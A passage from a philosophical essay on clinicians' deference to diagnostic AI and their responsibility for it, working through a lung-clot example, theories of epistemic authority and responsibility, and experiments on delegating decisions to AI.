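In the second row, her confidence is poorly calibrated, meaning it does not match how often she is right. She feels as sure as before but is right in only 85% of her confident cases and 75% of the rest. In the third row, the scans she feels sure about are also easy for the algorithm, which is right in 98% of them and 82% of the others. In both rows she would do better to follow the algorithm even when she is confident. Keeping her own verdict helps only if she can pick out cases in which she is more accurate than the algorithm is in those same cases.

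Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. If the physician and the algorithm err independently, both are wrong in 2% of all cases, which is under 3% of the cases in which they agree. If they tend to err on the same difficult scans, and both are wrong in 8% of all cases, more than 9% of their agreements are wrong. The algorithm is then right in about 86% of disagreements. If more than two diagnoses are possible, both may be wrong even when they disagree.

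A defender of preemption can accept all this, because authority is relative to a domain. If the physician is more accurate than the algorithm in cases where she is confident, it is not an authority for her in those cases. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a limited thesis of this general kind, on which one may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases. This reply is fair, but the defender must then concede that the physician cannot discard her own reasons as soon as the output appears. Her confidence rests on those reasons, so she has to consult them to find out whether the case is one where the algorithm lacks authority.

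*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, reports that highly experienced clinicians sought a second opinion from AI in a small number of cases where they still had doubts after applying their own judgement. They disagreed about whether this was like asking a more expert colleague, a peer or a less expert one. Whether this improves their diagnoses depends on how accurate they are when they feel no need to ask, and interviews cannot establish that.

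### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange rejects AI preemptionism. He draws on three familiar objections to preemption and argues that each applies with more force to software.

One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference. Authorities make mistakes and may miss a reason that a less expert person has, and users easily forget this when a program looks infallible. In the worked example, the physician who always follows the algorithm loses 2.5 percentage points in this way.

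Lange's second objection is that deference can entrench a bad authority, because people who have learned to replace their own reasons with the authority's may have few left that could show them it is bad. Philosophers first raised this worry about people in irrational communities, and Lange adds that algorithms can shape what their users see without the users noticing. Suppose the lung-clot program starts to miss clots after a hospital buys a new scanner. If physicians drop their suspicions whenever the program finds nothing, they will order few further tests and discover few of the misses, so its record will continue to look good.

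Finally, a clinician who defers preemptively may lose her own reasons without gaining any to replace them. Another doctor can partly reconstruct a human specialist's reasoning even when the specialist doesn't explain it, but an opaque program gives only its verdict. Suppose the man mentions on his way out that his calf is swollen, which can be a sign of a clot in the leg. A physician who has kept her reasons in mind will see at once that this fits her suspicion. One who has replaced them with "no clot" may not make the connection. A preemptionist could answer that she was meant to stop relying on her reasons, not to forget them, but in a busy department she may well do both.

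Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He gives it the form of a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
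4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the clinician should defer to the system, so the view involves less weighing than its name suggests. A preemptionist who allows exceptions could accept much the same rule. The main difference is that Lange expects her to keep her own reasons in mind, so that she can notice when a condition holds and then weigh them against the output or ask the system for an updated assessment.

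A busy clinician applying the rule could hardly investigate during a shift where the program has been validated or which errors it repeats, but the hospital could do that beforehand and display the results next to the output. A note such as "not validated for this scanner" takes a few seconds to read. Checking for a conflicting authority takes longer, because someone has to find a radiologist, and at night there may not be one in the building.

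Only the clinician can check for reasons that the program did not take into account, and to do so she has to know what information it used. The condition is also too easy to meet. A program that reads only scans does not take into account the patient's pain, history or appearance, so she could always find a reason not to defer. The rule would be more useful if it required a reason that the program did not take into account and that is strong enough to change the answer. She could also record her own assessment and how sure she is of it before she sees the output, since she may not be able to judge afterwards how confident she was.

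Lange admits that few current systems will easily meet his requirements for being an authority. He thinks some narrow imaging systems come close, provided they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

### Disagreement with a source that gives no reasons

Lange's condition about a conflicting authority may give a clinician reason to stop and think, but it does not specify how to settle the disagreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss an influential treatment of this problem by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020). In the example, a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses of a skin disease with similar confidence. Unlike a colleague's opinion, an opaque algorithm's output comes with no reasons she can examine. She also cannot just compare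 their confidence levels, because complex algorithms are often overconfident and a confidence of 0.8 may not mean the same for her as for the algorithm. Grote and Berens nevertheless think that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, especially for a novice, since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

On their account, the clinician's own authority suffers, although she has no proper basis for granting authority to the algorithm. She also has an incentive to decide defensively, protecting herself more than the patient. If she follows the algorithm and it is wrong, she can cite its accuracy in her defence, but if she follows her own judgement and is wrong, people may call her irresponsible for ignoring the algorithm. Fear of liability can add to this pressure. She therefore has a reason to follow the algorithm regardless of which of them is more likely to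 be right.

Grote and Berens are probably too pessimistic about settling such disagreements. In the worked example, the error rates alone imply that the physician should follow the algorithm when she is unsure and keep her own verdict when she is confident. She can do this without an explanation from the algorithm, but she needs separate figures for her accuracy when she is confident and when she is unsure, which most clinicians probably do not have.

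Even with good accuracy figures, a clinician who defers to a program can tell the patient little more than that it is usually right. Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that this is not enough for some medical decisions, perhaps most. A physician's expertise enables her to give advice, but if patients are to decide for themselves, she is entitled to give it only if she could explain her reasoning to them. She also has to judge how statistics about patients in general apply to the one in front of her. Funer accepts that accuracy is often sufficient. It may be sufficient for deciding whether a scan shows a clot, but not for deciding whether a frail patient should take a drug that could make him bleed.

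### Types of disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues build their analysis around a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in his lungs, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of drugs that prevent clotting. His doctor, Dr Parker, makes the same diagnosis, but she would give no treatment and monitor him closely.

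According to Pozzi and colleagues, the right response depends on why the clinician and the algorithm disagree. They may have different evidence. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and he has told her that he worries about bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. PE-TER may not have this information, so she can consider its recommendation together with anything it left out.

Alternatively, the doctor and the system may have the same evidence but weigh it differently. PE-TER might treat the earlier bleeding as a minor risk, while Dr Parker considers it serious. Clinical guidelines allow discretion here, and no test result establishes how much risk is acceptable.

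The disagreement may also be about values. A full dose is the cautious choice for someone who most wants to avoid another clot, while monitoring is cautious for someone more worried about a bleed. The right choice depends partly on what the patient cares about, which a figure for the system's accuracy does not measure.

Pozzi and colleagues use the case to criticise general rules. They object to routine deference because it gives too much weight to a system's performance and too little to everything else that goes into a treatment decision. They also object to official guidance, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires that humans be able to overrule AI systems but leaves open when they should. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel have proposed that a second physician should step in whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this takes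 time, which a patient with a lung clot may not have, and that the second physician may recommend a third treatment. The proposal also does not address what other researchers call false confirmation, in which the clinician and the system agree but are both wrong. In the worked example, this happened in 2% of cases when their errors were independent and in 8% when difficult scans misled both.

They conclude that no standard protocol can cover all disagreements, and suggest that Dr Parker might give a short course of the drugs as a compromise. This may be sensible, but it is not necessarily safer than either alternative, since it could expose the patient to some risk of bleeding without fully protecting him from clots. Their criticism of deference is more convincing for treatment decisions than for diagnosis. A patient either has a clot or does not, and a hospital that knows how accurate its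 program and its physicians are could reasonably set a default for that question.

The emergency physician suspected that the man had a clot, but her program reported none. She may well have been right to defer to its reading of the scan. However, she also had evidence the program lacked, namely the symptoms that made her order the scan, so its result was a reason to lower her suspicion but not to discard it. The program had given no verdict on whether he could go home, so she still had to judge that herself.

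## From following the algorithm to disowning the decision

Suppose the emergency physician did let "no clot" replace her own judgement. Then the discharge was not her decision (premise 3), and she answers only for decisions that are hers (premise 4). This reasoning is tempting because she did not weigh the chest pain against the scan, and if the man's family ask what made his lungs look normal, she will not know. Pozzi and colleagues hold that a clinician answers to a patient by reconstructing the reasons for what she did. A physician who has no such reasons may conclude that she is not the person who should answer the family.

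She would have been in much the same position if a radiologist had read the scan. She could have said "the radiologist cleared him", and most people would agree that the radiologist had to answer for the reading, though the discharge was still her decision. When she says "the system cleared him", there is no radiologist to answer for the reading. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that a clinician cannot transfer her accountability to a system that has no capacity for ethical judgement. The sentence about the system may sound like an excuse because it resembles the one about the radiologist, but that is a guess about how clinicians think.

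### What the physician controlled and what she knew

A person is usually excused if she did not know what she was doing or lacked control over it. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, summarises Andreas Matthias's argument that learning machines take away both knowledge and control. Such a machine can change its own rules while it operates, so nobody has enough control over what it does to take responsibility for it.

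This argument is about the machine's output, but the family are asking about the discharge, and the physician had ordinary control over that. She could have kept the man in overnight, ordered another test or telephoned a radiologist, so lack of control does not excuse her. A habit of clicking through results would not excuse her either, because, as Habli and colleagues add, losing control through recklessness is no excuse.

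Her ignorance is a better excuse, but it depends on what she was ignorant of. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, lists what a physician needs to settle before she can use a diagnostic program rationally. Besides the output and any explanation that comes with it, she needs a view on these questions:

- How accurate is the program in this kind of case?
- How much should an explanation add to her confidence in it?
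- How does she compare with it?
- How much weight should its answer therefore get?

The physician could be excused if she falsely believed that the program finds small clots as reliably as large ones. But to decide well, she did not need to know how the program turns pixels into a verdict, so not knowing this could not excuse her.

A false belief excuses the physician only if she is not to blame for having it. Philosophers trace such blame to an earlier "benighting act", which leaves the person ignorant when she later does harm. Suppose the hospital held a briefing on the program's weaknesses and the physician skipped it. On the strictest view, she is to blame only if she knew at some point that she was doing wrong, for instance if she skipped the briefing believing that patients might suffer as a result. Few people skip briefings believing that, so on this view hardly anyone is to blame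 for ignorance. Others think she is to blame if her ignorance came from a vice such as laziness or overconfidence, whether or not she noticed the vice.

Mishra leans toward the more practical test of whether the physician could reasonably have foreseen the harm, partly because courts use a similar test in negligence cases. Mishra also thinks that a physician is less to blame when the relevant knowledge was hard to get. Working out how a program's average accuracy applies to one patient takes statistical reasoning outside most physicians' normal skills. The emergency physician therefore has a partial excuse if she had to do this alone, but very little excuse if the hospital had told her that the program misses small clots.

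### Relying on the program is also a decision

The main reply to premise 3 is that the physician decided to accept the program's verdict. Mishra points out that a clinician who reaches a diagnosis with such a program necessarily takes some position on its reliability, even if she never thinks about it. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a paper on clinical reasoning with machine learning, makes the similar point that clinicians vouch for the tools they use, openly or by implication.

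The physician also has reasons for relying on the program. She can tell the family that it reads scans more accurately than she does and that she saw nothing to suggest it was wrong about the patient. These reasons are about the program rather than his lungs, but they are her own, and the family can question them. So even if a decision is hers only when it comes from her own judgement, the decision to discharge him was hers, because it came from her judgement of the program.

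Someone defending the physician could say that she made no such judgement, and just saw the result and moved on to the next patient. This makes premise 3 more plausible but premise 4 much less plausible. A doctor who prescribes penicillin and forgets to check for an allergy has made no judgement about the allergy, and nobody thinks this excuses her. People are responsible for oversights as well as for considered decisions. The argument therefore fails whether or not the physician thought about the program.

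Premise 4 has a further problem if "answer for" means "owe an account of". Giubilini discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, but still ought to apologise to the family and explain what happened. Giubilini also reports Maximilian Kiener's solution, which is that a person has to answer for an outcome if he helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no explanation, because he had no duty to guard against breaking vases. The physician did have a duty to guard against sending a man home with an untreated clot, so she owes him an account even if she is blameless.

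That account would cover her choice to rely on the program, whether she checked that it suited this patient, and what she did with the result. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2022), in *Responsibility beyond design*, add some longer-term duties. Physicians should know the range of reasonable outputs, notice when their own skills decline, and monitor whether the program is becoming less accurate. Monitoring the program seems better suited to a hospital, because a physician who sees a few clots a month could hardly notice that it now finds 90% of them instead of 95%.

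Relying on the program may also be the right decision. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that if a program demonstrably reduces error at some task, a clinician who unjustifiably declines to use it fails in her professional responsibility. She would be accountable for that refusal, just as she is for trusting a bad program.

Even with a correct diagnosis, the emergency physician would still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. When it reports a raised risk, some physicians would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are trying to be safe, but they act differently on the same prediction. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision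 Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains more generally that what to do also depends on what matters to the patient, which no statistical output supplies. Premise 3 therefore covers at most the physician's view about the clot, not her decision about discharge.

### Three versions of the case

How much the reply proves depends on her circumstances. Imagine first that it is a quiet afternoon, a radiologist is two doors away, and the physician has noticed that the man's calf is swollen. The program reports "no clot" and she sends him home. She is to blame, because she had a reason to doubt the result and an easy way to check it. She can't excuse herself by saying that she deferred to a better source, since the program had no information about the calf.

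Now suppose the department is full, no radiologist is available, and the man has only vague chest pain. The clinician ordered the scan as a precaution, and the hospital has validated the program on its own scanner. She is probably not to blame, but if we excuse her because she decided reasonably, we are still treating the decision as hers. She owes the man an explanation, just as the lorry driver owes one.

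Smith and colleagues describe a clinician in something like this position as facing a "no-win dilemma". The makers warn her that the system can be wrong and that she should double-check it, but they also tell her that it notices things she cannot. She is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a correct one. This seems right about how people may treat her afterwards, but not about whether she deserves it, because a reasonable decision does not become a fault when it turns out badly.

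Their test for responsibility makes this harder to see, because they count harm as reasonably foreseeable if anyone can foresee that such a system might make an error. By that test, the physician could foresee every error the program will make, including this one. A fairer test would be whether she had such strong reason to expect an error in this patient's case that a careful physician would have acted differently.

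In the last version, hospital policy requires sending home every patient with a "no clot" result. She could protest, or tell the man to come back if he gets worse, but she has little freedom to keep him. Premise 3 is now close to true, because the hospital made the decision. But the program is assistive only in name, because she no longer controls the decision it informs. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would prohibit such forced automation.

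Her excuse in this version also doesn't depend on the program's epistemic authority, since she would have the same excuse if the policy told her to toss a coin. It therefore doesn't support an argument based on that authority. And if the policy only forbids her to change the program's reading in the record, she can still keep the man in overnight, so discharging him remains her decision.

### Why the word "assistive" may not help

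The line "for decision support only" contradicts premise 3, because it implies that the decision is the clinician's. It does not address premise 1, that the program is better placed to know, or premise 2, that its verdict should replace hers. She can therefore agree with the line and still believe that her own judgement has nothing to add. She would say that she was formally in charge, but she might hesitate if asked whether the decision had really been up to her.

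The interview study *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* also suggests that clinicians who think of AI as an "expert guide" implicitly treat it as an epistemic authority. Because they are obliged to use the best information available for their patients, they will find it hard to justify ignoring the AI. This pressure may affect how accountable they feel, though the study bases this suggestion on an interpretation of what clinicians said in interviews, not on a measurement of felt responsibility.

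If this hypothesis about why the label may fail is correct, the label should change what clinicians say about who is in charge more than how often they follow wrong advice. It should also have the least effect on clinicians who think the program is far better than they are. A warning that challenges premise 1, such as "misses most small clots", should work better. If the label worked equally well whatever clinicians thought of the program, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. A trial of responsibility statements could test part of this if researchers also asked participants how good they thought they were compared with the program. The label may instead fail because clinicians take it for a legal disclaimer and do not read it.

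### Explanation or validation

The physician might object that she cannot answer for a result that nobody could explain to her. Holm sets out two competing positions on whether a clinician needs an explanation before she uses an opaque output. On the Explanation View, she is justified in using the output only if she is offered an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices.

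Durán and Jongsma are closer to the second position. They defend computational reliabilism, on which a clinician is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that a process is reliable can include tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results are not a quirk of the model, a history of successful use, and expert judgement. They doubt that explanations can provide the same justification. Explanations usually come from a second program built to display the workings of the first, and the clinician then needs a reason to trust the second program.

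They think reliability justifies the physician in believing "no clot", but not in acting on that belief without further thought, as their sepsis example shows.

Another objection to explanations concerns heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heat map can show that one corner of the lung influenced the output without showing which feature there mattered. The clinician is then likely to assume that the program responded to whatever she sees there. Holm answers that developers can add text to the map, and that a simplified explanation can still be a real one. The ideal gas law, for example, helps people understand gases although it does not describe any actual gas perfectly.

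Holm accepts that validation alone may sometimes justify a clinician in deferring to an algorithm, but asks for more when doctor and patient decide together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and telling her that the system is usually right doesn't answer that question. Durán and Jongsma would reply that her doctor needs to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. Explaining the treatments would help her compare side effects, but it would not tell her why the system ranked this operation first.

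For reading a scan, validation may well be enough. The German medical students interviewed for *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding* saw validation as the most important starting point for using AI systems, although their opinion does not settle the philosophical question.

Neither view helps the physician disown her decision. If the Explanation View is right, she should not have used an unexplained output and must answer for doing so. If the Validation View is right, she did not need an explanation, so the lack of one is no excuse. Durán and Jongsma compare medical AI to MRI scanners, which physicians do not fully understand but are still responsible for using. The comparison shows that a person can answer for using a tool without knowing how it works, though it is imperfect because a scanner produces an image for someone to interpret, while the lung-clot program produces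 the interpretation.

### Responsibility gaps and responsibility diffusion

The physician is responsible for relying on the program, but this doesn't settle who is responsible for the program's error. If nobody can be held responsible for it, there is a responsibility gap. Bleher and Braun think this framing directs attention to the wrong problem. In their view, AI first causes responsibility diffusion, and a gap follows only if nobody manages that diffusion.

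Bleher and Braun's example is a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. At an ordinary tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to agree on a treatment plan. The digital version is a neural network that learns from physicians' past decisions. It compares the patient's data with earlier cases, scores options such as surgery, radiation and drug treatment, and lists similar patients. Bleher and Braun admit that it is unclear how the system would work in everyday practice.

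Because the network learns from past decisions, a high score may mean only that doctors have usually chosen that treatment for similar patients. Such a score has less authority than evidence about which treatment works best. More people are also involved in the decision, since earlier doctors' habits now influence the recommendation.

Bleher and Braun imagine a clinician who disagrees with a system's recommendation to operate but follows it because the system has always been right before. The patient's general health makes surgery dangerous, and the patient is seriously harmed. They ask whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable. It may not be, but she had a reason to object and did not act on it, so she bears some responsibility even if others do too.

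In a harder example, the clinician interprets the output sensibly and the software runs as intended, but the historical data are biased against some group of patients. Responsibility could then lie with whoever chose the data, whoever approved the system, or the hospital that bought it. Bleher and Braun say the answer depends on what caused the failure, who knew about it, and who could be expected to have control.

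A responsibility gap for the program's error would mean that nobody answers for that error, but the physician would still answer for the discharge. Diffusion would mean that other people answer as well, which does not automatically reduce her share. If two people push a car off a cliff, neither can halve the blame by pointing at the other. But diffusion can make each person feel less responsible, as in the bystander effect, where nobody in a group feels responsible enough to act. Bleher and Braun mention this danger, and it is one way a gap could arise in practice.

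Their claim that gaps come from mismanagement is less convincing when everyone has behaved well. A carefully tested program may miss a clot that no one could have expected it to miss, and then there may be no mismanagement and nobody to blame. But such accidents happened in medicine before AI, and if Kiener is right about the lorry driver, someone may still owe the patient an explanation.

### Against leaving responsibility with clinicians by default

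This does not mean the physician should answer for everything. Smith and colleagues argue in *Bioethics* that developers should share responsibility for harm. They say the clinician now serves as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs blame that belongs partly to others, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

One defence of this arrangement is that the clinician is in charge so that she can catch bad advice. Smith and colleagues reply that she is badly placed to do so when she cannot question the system's reasoning. They also argue that developers intend to influence patients' care and should therefore accept a duty of care towards them. Developers meet the same two conditions for responsibility as the clinician does, because they freely choose to put their systems into clinics and can foresee that clinicians will sometimes follow harmful advice without noticing.

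Warning clinicians to be careful may relieve developers of some of their responsibility, but not all of it, because developers know that clinicians will miss some errors. They can also predict that some outputs will be unpredictable, even if nobody can predict a particular one.

Smith and colleagues illustrate shared responsibility with a system that researchers built to predict deaths from pneumonia but never used on patients. In its data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so the system predicted a lower risk for them. If a hospital had used it, a clinician might have sent home someone who needed urgent treatment. Both the clinician and the developers would have been accountable for the harm, because the clinician should have known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and the developers should have found the error.

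Physicians described the same imbalance in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, saying that they remain responsible although they do not control how the systems are designed or function. One thought it would be better if developers shared this responsibility, but did not expect them to. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that a clinician's role could shrink to a "sense check" on the AI while she remains legally liable for the result.

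Smith and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers share the responsibility and the cost of compensation. They prefer this to searching for one person to censure, partly because it is nearly impossible to establish which programmer contributed to which error. They also warn that clinicians who had to carry all the responsibility would be justified in refusing to use AI systems, and patients would lose the benefits.

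This is a good argument against making the clinician answer alone, but it gives her no reason to disown the decision. Smith and colleagues say explicitly that the developer's responsibility does not relieve her of hers. Suppose the maker of the lung-clot program knew that it missed small clots but mentioned this only deep in the manual, and the hospital failed to pass the warning on. The maker and the hospital each have to answer for their part. The physician still has to explain why she sent home a man in whom she had suspected a clot, and her explanation can rightly include that neither of them had told her.

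## Other reasons for disowning a decision

The emergency physician may say that the system cleared the man because she expects people to blame her less if a program was involved. Or she may have accepted the result because eleven people were waiting and she had no time to question it. In either case, she may not think that the system reads scans better than she does. Self-protection and workplace pressure are alternatives to the explanation from perceived authority, since neither requires her to believe premise 1.

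Her remark fits all three explanations, but they predict different things if the circumstances change:

| Change | Perceived authority | Self-protection | Workplace pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the program is less accurate than she is | She disowns less | Little change while others accept the excuse | Little change |
| The patient does well | She credits the program | She takes the credit | She still says she was rushed |
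| Nobody will review the decision | Little change | She disowns less | She overrules more, if review was what made it costly |
| Overruling takes no extra time or paperwork | Little change | Little change | She overrules more and has less to disown |

The patient's recovery is probably the easiest of these changes to study. A physician who thinks the program knows better should credit it for finding a clot as readily as she blames it for missing one. A physician who wants an excuse has no reason to credit the program when the patient does well. The absence of review is a less clear test, because people also make excuses to avoid guilt, which they can feel even if no one finds out.

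Time pressure explains why she followed the result better than it explains why she then names the program. If she followed it only because she was short of time, she would naturally complain about the hospital that left her alone with eleven patients.

### Software as a moral buffer

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "displacement of responsibility" for cases in which people see their conduct as dictated by an authority and so do not feel personally responsible for it. He counted it among the mechanisms of moral disengagement, by which people switch off the self-criticism that would normally restrain them. The standard case is a soldier who was "only following orders". People can obey such an authority without believing that it knows anything. The lung-clot program gives no orders, so the physician fits Bandura's description only if she takes "no clot" as an instruction to discharge.

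Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that software can create a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves from their actions. She distinguishes this buffer from moral disengagement, which it can make easier. The buffer comes from an object or a procedure, such as a computer interface.

Her main concern is weapons that people can fire by computer from over 1,000 miles away. She compares this with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. The volunteers were about twice as likely to refuse when that person was close by as when he was in another room. Physical distance explains little about the emergency physician's case, because she had examined the patient herself.

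Cummings also gives a medical example, which does not depend on distance. Hospitals use a scoring system called APACHE to judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation, and its predictions are generally thought to hold for groups of patients, not for individuals. Cummings imagines staff who tell themselves that the computer, not they, decided to turn off the life support.

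This explanation only partly competes with perceived authority. In Cummings's account, overworked staff come to rely on APACHE because its recommendations have been consistently accurate, and the danger grows once they regard it as a legitimate authority. A doctor who thought poorly of the program could still use it to disown a decision, but she expects more trouble from one who thinks well of it. She offers no data on clinicians. The nearest evidence she cites is Friedman and Millett's interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

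### Whether the excuse works

People can use software as an excuse without claiming that it is an epistemic authority. When Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) describe the exchange in an early version of *Hiding Behind Machines*.

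In the published version of their study, Feier and colleagues (2022) tested whether individuals can. They gave 149 people at a German university five minutes each to solve ten picture puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to count their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room. The computer then drew one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money if it was correct.

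Participants also judged the person whose choice affected their own pay. They could add or subtract up to 40 units, worth €4, and set an amount for each combination of choice and outcome before they knew which one had occurred. After a bad outcome, the average adjustments were:

| Source of the wrong answer | Human delegate available | Algorithm available |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own work | +7.29 | +8.53 |
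| The delegate | +8.26 | +12.96 |
| Difference | 0.97 (p = 0.559) | 4.43 (p = 0.041) |

All four averages are rewards, so avoiding "punishment" mostly means earning a larger reward. When the outcome was bad, participants who had relied on the algorithm earned about 44 cents more than those who had decided alone. Relying on another person brought no significant benefit. When the outcome was good, delegating to either one made no significant difference.

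Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. Their figures support this only weakly, because they tested the gap for the algorithm and the gap for the human delegate separately and never compared the two. The gap for the algorithm is 3.46 units larger, but a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

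Participants didn't seem to use the excuse either. The share who delegated to the algorithm (56%) was not significantly different from the share who delegated to another person (46%). The number of errors participants thought they had made predicted much better whether they would delegate. This is close to what perceived authority predicts, since they delegated when they expected someone or something else to do the task better. The experiment also measured attributed responsibility, not whether those who delegated felt less responsible.

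### Delegating without deferring

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) provides better evidence that people can shift responsibility to software they do not regard as more knowledgeable. In its dictator game, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, who had to accept the division. They could involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT only carried out the transfer, by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program took its place under the same rules.

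About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, and they gave significantly less money. Those who considered it more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Perceived epistemic authority can hardly explain this, because the decision did not depend on knowledge. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that many people see AI as able to bear moral responsibility, which makes selfish behaviour feel easier.

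Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have been planning to give less anyway. But people with more generous dispositions, who would normally be expected to give more, were more likely to involve it, which makes this explanation less likely. They may have involved it because they had more guilt to avoid.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports a related result. When participants reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they wrote rules for a machine to follow, about 75% were honest, and when they gave it only a goal, over 84% cheated. In the institute's interview *Tempted to cheat*, Zoe Rahwan says that a vague goal provides "a sort of plausible deniability".

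The physician did not tell her program what to find, so her case differs from this one. But if she never recorded what she thought before she saw the result, her part in the decision is similarly unclear, because neither she nor anyone else could easily establish afterwards whether the program had changed her mind. If she had written "clot likely" in the notes first, she could still say that the program cleared him, but she would also have to explain why she dropped her suspicion.

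### Beliefs that make delegation easier

A person's wish to avoid responsibility for a decision may lead them to sincerely believe that an algorithm is better at making it. Hüholt and Szech (2026) looked for this effect in two experiments with over 5,600 participants, reported in *Trusting machines with morality*.

Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to another person. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to another person.

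The second experiment also varied whether the choice was real. Some participants knew that one in ten donations would be paid, while the others knew that none would be. Everyone then rated AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants also delegated to the AI more often when the choice was real, at about 30% compared with 26%.

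Hüholt and Szech infer that people raised their opinion of AI when they had a use for it. This fits the data well, because participants were randomly assigned to the conditions and existing enthusiasm for AI should not explain the difference. But the rise was small, at 0.18 points, and the average remained below the midpoint of the scale. Participants may also have thought harder about what an AI could do when real children were going to benefit.

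This result makes it harder to use people's stated reasons as evidence. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people delegate to AI because they see it as an authority, and to other people to protect themselves. However, "it will decide better" is also a more flattering reason to give than "I didn't want to decide", and it is only believable when the delegate might have some special ability.

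The emergency physician would find this kind of belief harder to hold. A scan either shows a clot or does not, so researchers can measure how often a program finds one, whereas nobody can say whether one mosquito net is better than seven courses of vitamins. If she has seen the figures, she cannot easily persuade herself that a poor program is good, but if she hasn't, self-protection and perceived authority may be difficult to separate even in her case. A researcher could learn more by asking for her opinion of the program before the shift and again after it had missed a clot. If she is protecting herself, she should keep a high opinion of the program longer than she would if a colleague had used it in the same way.

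### Pressure at work

None of these participants had patients waiting to be seen. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes how introducing algorithmic decision support can affect an organisation's employees. The people who have to use the system usually had no say in adopting it, but they remain responsible for the decisions. Their managers expect them to decide faster and handle more cases, yet they are also supposed to check suggestions from an algorithm they may only partially understand. These demands conflict, and managers can measure how many cases are finished much more easily than how carefully the suggestions are checked.

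Employees sometimes resist the system. Adensamer and colleagues cite Angèle Christin's research on criminal justice and web journalism, in which managers stressed how effective the new systems were while employees avoided using them as much as they could. Other work they cite suggests that people with little say may accept a system's output without questioning it. These people might think no more highly of the system than the employees who avoid it, and may accept its output because they cannot avoid using it.

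Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, make a similar argument about medicine. They distinguish decision support from "decision substitution", in which the clinician adopts a recommendation with little or no assessment of her own. A company may sell its program as support, but clinicians under pressure to be productive may use it as a substitute. Janhonen and colleagues think substitution is the result whenever nobody could assess what went into the recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, even if the program is labelled as support.

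One of their examples is a program that helps hospitals plan discharges. It might recommend sending a patient home with physiotherapy because it has no record that he lives up several flights of stairs and cannot walk even on level ground. A clinician could discover the problem by asking him about his home, but this takes time that the program was supposed to save. She might miss this easily caught error even if she didn't think the program knew more about his home than he did.

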